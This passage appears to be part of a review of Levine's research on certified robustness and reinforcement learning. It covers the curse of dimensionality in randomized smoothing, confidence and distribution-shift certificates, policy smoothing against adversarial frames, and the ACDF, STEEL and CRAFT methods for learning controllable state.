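Wang and Feizi also list two later variants of the method. Run-Off Election holds the vote in two stages, which gives larger certificates. Temporal Aggregation trains its classifiers on data from different periods to protect against attackers who start too late or stop too soon.

### The curse of dimensionality

Levine's methods extend smoothing to L0 and L1 distance. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine, Goldstein and Feizi, 2020) showed that for Lp distances with p greater than 2, smoothing gives much weaker guarantees on large images.

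The Lp size of an attack is (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + …)^(1/p), where δᵢ is the change to the i-th input value. As p grows, the largest single change counts for more, and L∞ is simply that largest change. An attack with a small L∞ size can still alter every value in the image, so its L2 size can be large. With d input values, an existing L2 certificate R therefore guarantees an Lp radius of only

R / d^(1/2 − 1/p)

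for p of 2 or more. For L∞ this is R/√d.

In the earlier Gaussian smoothing example, σ is 0.25 and the leading class wins 97.7 percent of the noisy copies, which gives an L2 radius of 0.5. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values. Dividing the L2 radius by the square root of that number, about 55, gives an L∞ radius of 0.009, or 2.3 of the 255 brightness levels. An ImageNet image at the usual size has 150,528 values, so the L∞ radius falls to 0.0013, or a third of one level. That certificate is useless because the smallest possible change to a stored image is one level.

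Another kind of noise might be expected to do better. Kumar and colleagues proved that the largest radius any certificate could give is at most

σ / (2√2 × d^(1/2 − 1/p)) × [1/√(1 − p₁) + 1/√p₂]

where p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares of the top two classes. In the example, the limit is 5.4 brightness levels for CIFAR-10 and 0.77 for ImageNet. So at this noise level and with these vote shares, no choice of noise within the theorem's scope can certify even one level on ImageNet.

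The proof uses a base classifier that depends only on the sum of all d input values. An attacker who adds ε to every value raises the sum by εd. Independent noise with standard deviation σ on each value partly cancels out, so the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of σ√d. An ε of around σ/√d is therefore enough to change the vote. The shape of the noise hardly matters, since the sum of many independent amounts approximately follows a bell curve.

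The theorem assumes that the noise added to each input value is independent and drawn from the same symmetric distribution, with mean zero and continuous support. It also assumes that the leading class receives at least half of the votes. The certificate can use only the vote shares, so the limit does not apply to methods that use more information about the base classifier. For p below 2, the bound is too weak to matter, so it does not conflict with Levine's L1 certificates.

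More noise would enlarge the radius, and large images might tolerate it because neighboring pixels repeat much of the same information. If σ could grow in proportion to √d without reducing the top class's share of the votes, the L∞ certificate would not shrink as images got larger. Kumar and colleagues found some support for this when they compared CIFAR-10 images at three resolutions. At low noise, the higher-resolution versions had larger certificates. But real datasets with larger images usually pose harder tasks. At the same noise level, the median L2 certificate was not substantially larger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, so the L∞ certificate shrank almost as fast as the formula predicts. Changing the shape of the noise while keeping σ fixed had almost no effect on the vote shares.

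The paper ended by recommending noise that adapts to each input. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that the adaptive methods then available suffered from the same curse. It proposes adding the noise in a space with fewer dimensions, after discarding features that carry little information. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) also uses smoothing in fewer dimensions, to get better L2 certificates for large images. *Position* (2025), a paper on whether certified robustness makes models secure, still describes the approach of Cohen and colleagues as the best-performing way to derive a certificate from Gaussian noise.

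### Confidence scores and shifting data

Kumar was also first author of two papers that certify something other than a label. In *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) note that ordinary smoothing counts a vote cast with 51 percent confidence the same as one cast with 99 percent. In their tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the size of a certificate was only weakly related to the network's confidence. They therefore average the network's confidence scores over the noisy copies and certify that no attack below a given size can push the average under a chosen threshold.

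Using the distribution of the scores, rather than only their average, makes this certificate much stronger. If the classifier gives "cat" a score of 0.55 on every possible noisy copy, no attack can lower the average, because the classifier gives that score everywhere. The average alone can't rule out a classifier that gives 1 on 55 percent of the copies and 0 on the rest, so with σ = 0.25 it would certify a radius of only about 0.03. The method records what share of the copies scores above each of many levels, applies the Gaussian formula to each share, and adds up the results. The certificate does not make the scores accurate, so the network can still be confidently wrong.

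*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022), which Levine wrote with Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, certifies accuracy over a whole population of images instead of the answer for each one. It measures the population's shift by Wasserstein distance, which here is roughly the average change per image. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, a shift of average L2 size ε can lower accuracy by at most erf(ε / (2√2 σ)), where erf is the error function, a standard function of the bell curve. For σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 16 percentage points. This limit holds even if an attacker leaves difficult images alone and concentrates the changes on vulnerable ones. The classifier needs only one noisy copy of each input, so it is about as fast as an ordinary network.

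The method also covers harmless changes, such as different lighting, if the noise varies the color or brightness of the whole image instead of individual pixels. For one type of color shift, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.1 percent regardless of the shift's size.

Kumar and colleagues also applied the theorem to "unlearnable" data, a form of poisoning. Someone who publishes photographs can alter them slightly so that a model trained on them does well on other altered photographs but badly on ordinary ones. If the alterations are small, the theorem limits the gap between a smoothed model's accuracy on altered photographs and its accuracy on ordinary ones, so the model can still learn from the data. In tests on CIFAR-10, the two accuracies were similar, but smoothing reduced overall accuracy substantially.

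## Reinforcement learning, from the doctorate to Texas

Levine came to reinforcement learning through randomized smoothing, with a 2021 paper on certifying an agent's total reward under attack. His next paper on the subject, from 2022, was about training agents to reach goals and became the third part of his dissertation. In Texas he studied how an agent can learn which parts of its surroundings it controls. The Texas papers also contain proofs, but these are about whether a method learns correctly and involve no attacker.

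### Certifying an agent's total reward

An agent playing a video game chooses an action for every frame, so an attacker who alters the frames gets many chances and can learn from each one. In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) limited the L2 size of all the attacker's changes over the whole game, taken together, to a budget B. The attacker can divide this budget between frames in any way. In Pong, for example, it makes sense to save it for moments when the ball is close to the paddle.

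Policy smoothing adds fresh Gaussian noise to each frame before the agent sees it. The agent acts on that one noisy copy without taking a vote, so the defense adds almost no computation during play.

The usual Gaussian certificate does not apply here, because it requires the attack to shift every noisy input by the same amount. In a game, the attacker can learn something about the noise the agent has just received by watching its moves, and can use this to choose the next change. The shift in the second frame can then depend on the noise in the first, so it is no longer the same for every noisy input.

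Kumar and colleagues solved this by extending the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics that identifies the outcome whose probability falls most when one distribution replaces another. Their proof works backward from the last frame. Once everything earlier is fixed, the remaining noise is an ordinary Gaussian cloud, which is the same in every direction. The worst possible damage then depends only on how much budget is left, so the attacker loses nothing by spending it all one frame sooner. Repeating this step moves the whole budget to the first frame, where there is nothing yet to adapt to. The guarantee is therefore the same as for a single image, with B as the size of the attack:

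P(success under attack) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

Here p is the chance of success with noise but no attack, and success is any yes-or-no outcome, such as winning. If an agent wins 97.7 percent of its games with noise alone, an attacker with a budget equal to σ cannot push the agent's winning rate below 84.1 percent. With twice that budget, the guarantee falls to 50 percent. No better general formula exists, because Kumar and colleagues constructed a one-step game in which an attack does exactly this much damage.

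Earlier certificates for agents covered each action separately and gave no useful guarantee about the total reward if an attack could change even one action. Policy smoothing certifies the total reward and allows individual actions to change. For games with a range of scores, it certifies the average score the way Kumar's earlier work certified average confidence.

The tests covered four standard environments:

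- Cartpole, in which the agent balances a pole for up to 200 steps
- Mountain Car, in which it has 999 steps to drive out of a valley
- a single round of Pong, which takes about 100 steps
- 250 steps of Freeway, a road-crossing game

The two video games used grayscale images of 84 by 84 pixels. Each certificate was based on 10,000 noisy games and held with 95 percent confidence. On Cartpole and Pong, the smoothed agents were guaranteed a higher average reward under any attack than undefended agents earned under an actual one. When Kumar and colleagues attacked the smoothed agents, the agents did much better than guaranteed, but the researchers could not tell whether the guarantee was too low or the attack too weak.

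The method failed on a full game of Pong, which lasts until one side has 21 points. The formula allows for a game in which one early change affects every later reward, but rounds of Pong are nearly independent. To attack every round, an attacker needs a budget that grows with the square root of the number of rounds, and the agent cannot tolerate a matching increase in noise. This seriously limits the method for any agent that has to work for long periods.

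### Learning to reach goals

In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, each attempt comes with a goal, such as a position for a robot's fingertips. The goal determines the rewards but not how the robot's body moves. A common approach trains a network Q(s, a, g) to predict the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less, if the agent takes action a in state s with goal g. After each recorded step to a new state s′, training pulls the prediction toward

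R(s′, g) + γ Q′(s′, a′, g)

where R is the reward just received, γ is the discount on later rewards, a′ is the agent's next action, and Q′ is an older copy of the network.

In *Goal-Conditioned Q-Learning as Knowledge Distillation*, Levine and Feizi (2022) treated the older copy of the network as a teacher and the current network as its student. Ordinary training passes on one number per step, the predicted value. Their method, ReenGAGE, also passes on the gradient, which shows how that value would change if each coordinate of the goal moved slightly. A goal with 15 coordinates supplies 15 extra numbers per step. The technique came from earlier work on distilling image classifiers. It works for goals because changing the goal does not change where an action leads, so the average of the gradients from recorded steps is the gradient of the average. It would fail for states or actions because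 they affect where the agent ends up.

The benefit depended on how many coordinates the goal had. The method clearly helped on a simple task of moving to a point in space with 10 and 20 coordinates. It also greatly sped up learning for a simulated robot hand with 15 goal coordinates, although giving the gradients too much weight made performance decline later in training. It did not help on a block-handling task with seven goal coordinates.

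Levine and Feizi's theoretical analysis also favors the new method. They studied environments in which an unknown rotation distorts every action and the agent has to learn that rotation, which has d(d − 1)/2 unknowns in d dimensions. Ordinary training gets one number from each recorded step and needs on the order of d² steps, while the new method gets d more numbers per step and needs only on the order of d steps. The proof assumes that the network already has the right mathematical form and lacks only the rotation, so it explains the advantage but does not predict its size in practice.

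A second version handles up to 200 goals at once, and the agent earns a reward for reaching any of them. It passes on how much each goal contributes to the predicted value, and it substantially outperformed the standard algorithm in two simulated navigation tasks. Levine and Feizi hoped to use it to make agents safer and more robust by giving them many backup goals in case one proved unreachable.

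### What the agent controls

The three Texas papers use the Exogenous Block MDP, or Ex-BMDP, which Efroni and colleagues introduced in 2022. Suppose a ceiling camera films a robot that moves between 20 marked spots in a busy railway station. Each image depends on two things. The robot's spot, s, changes only through its actions, and the same action from the same spot always has the same result. The arrangement of the crowd, e, changes at random and takes no notice of the robot:

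sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ), while eₜ₊₁ depends only on eₜ and chance

The "block" in the name means that no image could come from two different spots, so the image is always enough to locate the robot. The aim is to learn an encoder that identifies which of the 20 spots each image comes from, along with the map T of where each action leads. Planning any later task then means finding a route on a small map.

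The crowd makes this hard because it persists from one image to the next, so an algorithm can easily misclassify it as part of the state. Methods that compress images may keep the crowd because it fills so much of the picture. Methods that keep only what affects the current reward can discard parts of the robot's state that a later task needs. Levine lists interpretable representations for control among his interests, and a person can read a map of 20 spots directly.

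### Where AC-State fails

AC-State, a method by Lamb and colleagues, learns the encoder by training a network to predict, from two images taken k steps apart, the first action the robot took between them. The crowd doesn't help with this prediction, so the smallest encoder that supports the best predictions should keep the robot's position and drop everything else. Lamb and colleagues argued that it is enough to train on gaps of up to D steps, where D is the number of steps in the longest of the shortest routes between any two states.

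In *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024) found that this is wrong. Their simplest counterexample has four states, which can be pictured as rooms. Going left from the hall leads to the kitchen, then the pantry, then back to the hall. Going right leads to the study, then back to the hall. The robot has a choice only in the hall, because both actions have the same effect in the other rooms. The shortest route between any two rooms takes at most three steps, as from the kitchen to the study, so D is 3.

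| Steps after leaving the hall | Possible rooms if it first went left | Possible rooms if it first went right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | kitchen | study |
| 2 | pantry | hall |
| 3 | hall | kitchen or study |
| 4 | kitchen or study | pantry or hall |

For any given number of steps up to three, the robot can reach at most one of the pantry and the study. The network receives the number of steps as input, so it can predict the first action perfectly even if the encoder gives both rooms the same label. The smallest encoder can therefore merge them, and nobody could use the resulting map to send the robot specifically to the pantry. At four steps the difference matters, because the robot must have gone right first if it is in the pantry and left first if it is in the study.

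Longer gaps do not always help. If the study led to the hall through a library, both routes would take three steps. The robot could then never reach the kitchen and the pantry in the same number of steps from the same starting room, however long the gap. AC-State can merge the kitchen and pantry into a "left side" and the study and library into a "right side". From the left side, the next step sometimes leads to the hall and sometimes doesn't, so the map no longer predicts where actions lead.

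Levine and colleagues' corrected method, ACDF, makes two changes. It trains on gaps of up to 2D² + D steps, which is 21 for the four-room house, and it adds a second network that predicts the next encoded state from the current one and the action. The prediction task forces the encoder to separate the kitchen from the pantry in the five-room house, because they lead to different rooms. That task alone would not have fixed the problem in the four-room house, where the pantry and the study both lead to the hall, so both changes are necessary.

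They proved that with unlimited data, any encoder that does as well as possible on both tasks is correct. The theorem assumes that whoever collected the data chose actions without regard to the noise. The quadratic limit on gaps is necessary up to a constant factor, since ACDF fails in some environments when the gaps are shorter than about D²/4.

The experiments were small. The first set had only ten possible observations, so the computer could try every encoder. Here the prediction task also reduced the data needed in an environment where AC-State already worked. The second set used images of nine copies of a four-room maze, with the agent in one and randomly moving decoys in the other eight. Both methods succeeded in all 20 training runs on the original maze. On a version in which the agent could return to a position only at regular intervals, AC-State succeeded in 1 of 20 runs and ACDF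 in 19.

Levine and colleagues acknowledge that these failures are "in some sense 'edge cases.'" A single state in which the agent can stay put should be enough for AC-State to work with gaps of up to D. A robot that can stand still would usually meet this condition, but something that has to keep moving might not.

### STEEL: learning without resets

ACDF has no proven limit on how much data it needs. Efroni and colleagues had proved such a limit, but their algorithm requires the environment to return to the same starting state after every attempt. With a real robot, a person may have to carry it back. *Learning a Fast Mixing Exogenous Block MDP Using a Single Trajectory* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) presented STEEL, the first algorithm with a proven limit on the data needed to learn from one unbroken run.

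STEEL makes the robot repeat a fixed sequence of actions. Because there are finitely many spots and the same action from the same spot always has the same result, the robot must eventually enter a loop. Repeating this loop gives the algorithm many images of each spot on it without a reset. The algorithm leaves enough time between the images it uses for the crowd to rearrange itself.

The algorithm still has to work out how long the circuit is. For each possible length, starting with the longest, it collects images that would all show one spot if the guess were right, and others that would show only other spots. It then trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the guess is too long, the same spot appears in both sets and the classifier almost certainly fails. Once the circuit is on the map, the algorithm plans a new sequence that is certain to leave the known part of the map from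 any starting point. Every round adds at least one new connection, so the map is eventually complete. The algorithm then revisits each spot to collect more images and trains the encoder.

Up to constants and a logarithmic factor, the number of steps is at most

N·D·|S|²·|A|·log(|F|/δ) + |S|·|A|·t·log(N|F|/δ) + (|S|²·D + |S|·t)/ε · log(|F|/δ)

where |S| is the number of controllable states, N is a known upper limit on that number, |A| is the number of actions, and |F| is the number of classifiers the algorithm can choose from. The mixing time t is a known upper limit on how long the noise takes to largely forget its earlier state. With probability at least 1 − δ, the map is exactly right and the encoder errs on at most a share ε of the images of any state. The number of possible crowds does not appear in the formula, so the crowd can be as complicated as it likes provided that it rearranges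 itself reasonably fast.

Levine and colleagues tested STEEL on simulated combination locks with 20, 30 and 40 states, in which every wrong action sends the agent back to the start. Each observation had 512 binary values, nearly all of them noise. They also used the nine mazes, where the agent has 68 possible positions and the decoys can be arranged in 68⁸ ways, or about 460 trillion. STEEL learned the exact map and encoder in all 160 runs. With fixed settings, the locks took 1.9, 4.3 and 7.9 million steps, and the mazes took 41 million.

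AC-State and ACDF had needed only about 1,000 to 10,000 steps on the mazes. STEEL needed more partly because the other two methods used neural networks whose design favored attending to a single maze, and partly because its guarantee covers the worst case. But STEEL outperformed both on sufficiently large versions of some environments that are especially hard for them.

The tests are weak evidence of how STEEL would perform with real cameras, because each classifier it could choose from read only one value of the observation. The theory requires a training procedure that always finds a perfect classifier if one exists, which is impractical for models much more complicated than linear ones. Levine and colleagues also warn that even rare departures from deterministic movement, such as a robot's wheels occasionally slipping, can break the algorithm. They argue that two other assumptions are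 unavoidable without resets: that every state is reachable from every other, and that the learner knows a limit on the mixing time.

### CRAFT: learning from video

AC-State, ACDF and STEEL all require a record of the agent's actions, which most video lacks. Misra and colleagues proved in 2024 that learning an Ex-BMDP from video without this record is impossible in general. For example, if a video shows a robot and a pedestrian crossing a station, both move continuously and somewhat predictably, and the images don't show which of them the learner will later control, even with more footage of the same robot.

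In *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets*, Levine, Stone and Zhang (2025) showed that recordings of two agents can be enough to identify what the agents control, if the agents behave differently. The pedestrians follow the same patterns in both sets of recordings, so any difference between the sets must come from what the agents control.

Their algorithm, CRAFT, trains a model to estimate how likely each pair of consecutive frames is to come from agent A instead of agent B. If A turns left at a certain corner 80 percent of the time and B 40 percent, and both pass it equally often, a left turn is twice as likely to come from A and a right turn three times as likely to come from B. The model's estimates fall into two clusters, one for each turn, whatever the crowd is doing. Every recording starts in the same state, so CRAFT can sort the recordings by their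 first move, then sort each group by its second, and so on. It merges two groups when no classifier can distinguish their latest frames, since the agents have then reached the same place by different routes.

The theorem guarantees an accurate encoder from an amount of data that does not depend directly on the complexity of the noise. Both agents must make every possible move often enough. They must also differ at every state, so that the relative odds of any two next states differ between them by a factor of at least e^α. The bound on the data needed grows with the square of the recording's length and with 1/α⁴, so for similar agents, halving α raises it sixteenfold.

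The only experiment used recordings of 30 steps, with two controllable states and 128 binary values per frame. Agent A acted at random, and agent B stayed in its current state three quarters of the time. The table compares the encoders' average accuracy over 20 runs with that of two simpler methods, which pick the values that best identify the agent.

| Method | 500 recordings per agent | 1,000 | 5,000 |
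|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 86.4% | 97.7% | over 99.9% |
| Best value in single frames | 67.8% | 68.7% | 69.7% |
| Best values in pairs of frames | 87.4% | 86.1% | 82.1% |

Levine and colleagues designed the test to make the simpler methods fail. One decoy value matches the true state in about half of the recordings and is its opposite in the rest. A pair of frames therefore shows whether the state changed, which helps to identify the agent, but does not show what the state is. CRAFT starts from a known state and tracks it through each recording, so detecting when the state changes is enough.

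Like STEEL, CRAFT requires a small number of controllable states and movement without randomness. It also assumes that the recorded agents ignored the noise. This is hard to accept for robots moving among people, one of the uses the paper proposes, because a competent robot steps around pedestrians. Levine and colleagues reply that anything experts react to may be worth including in the learned state, even if they cannot control it. That is a reasonable case for trying the method on such recordings, but the theorem does not cover them.
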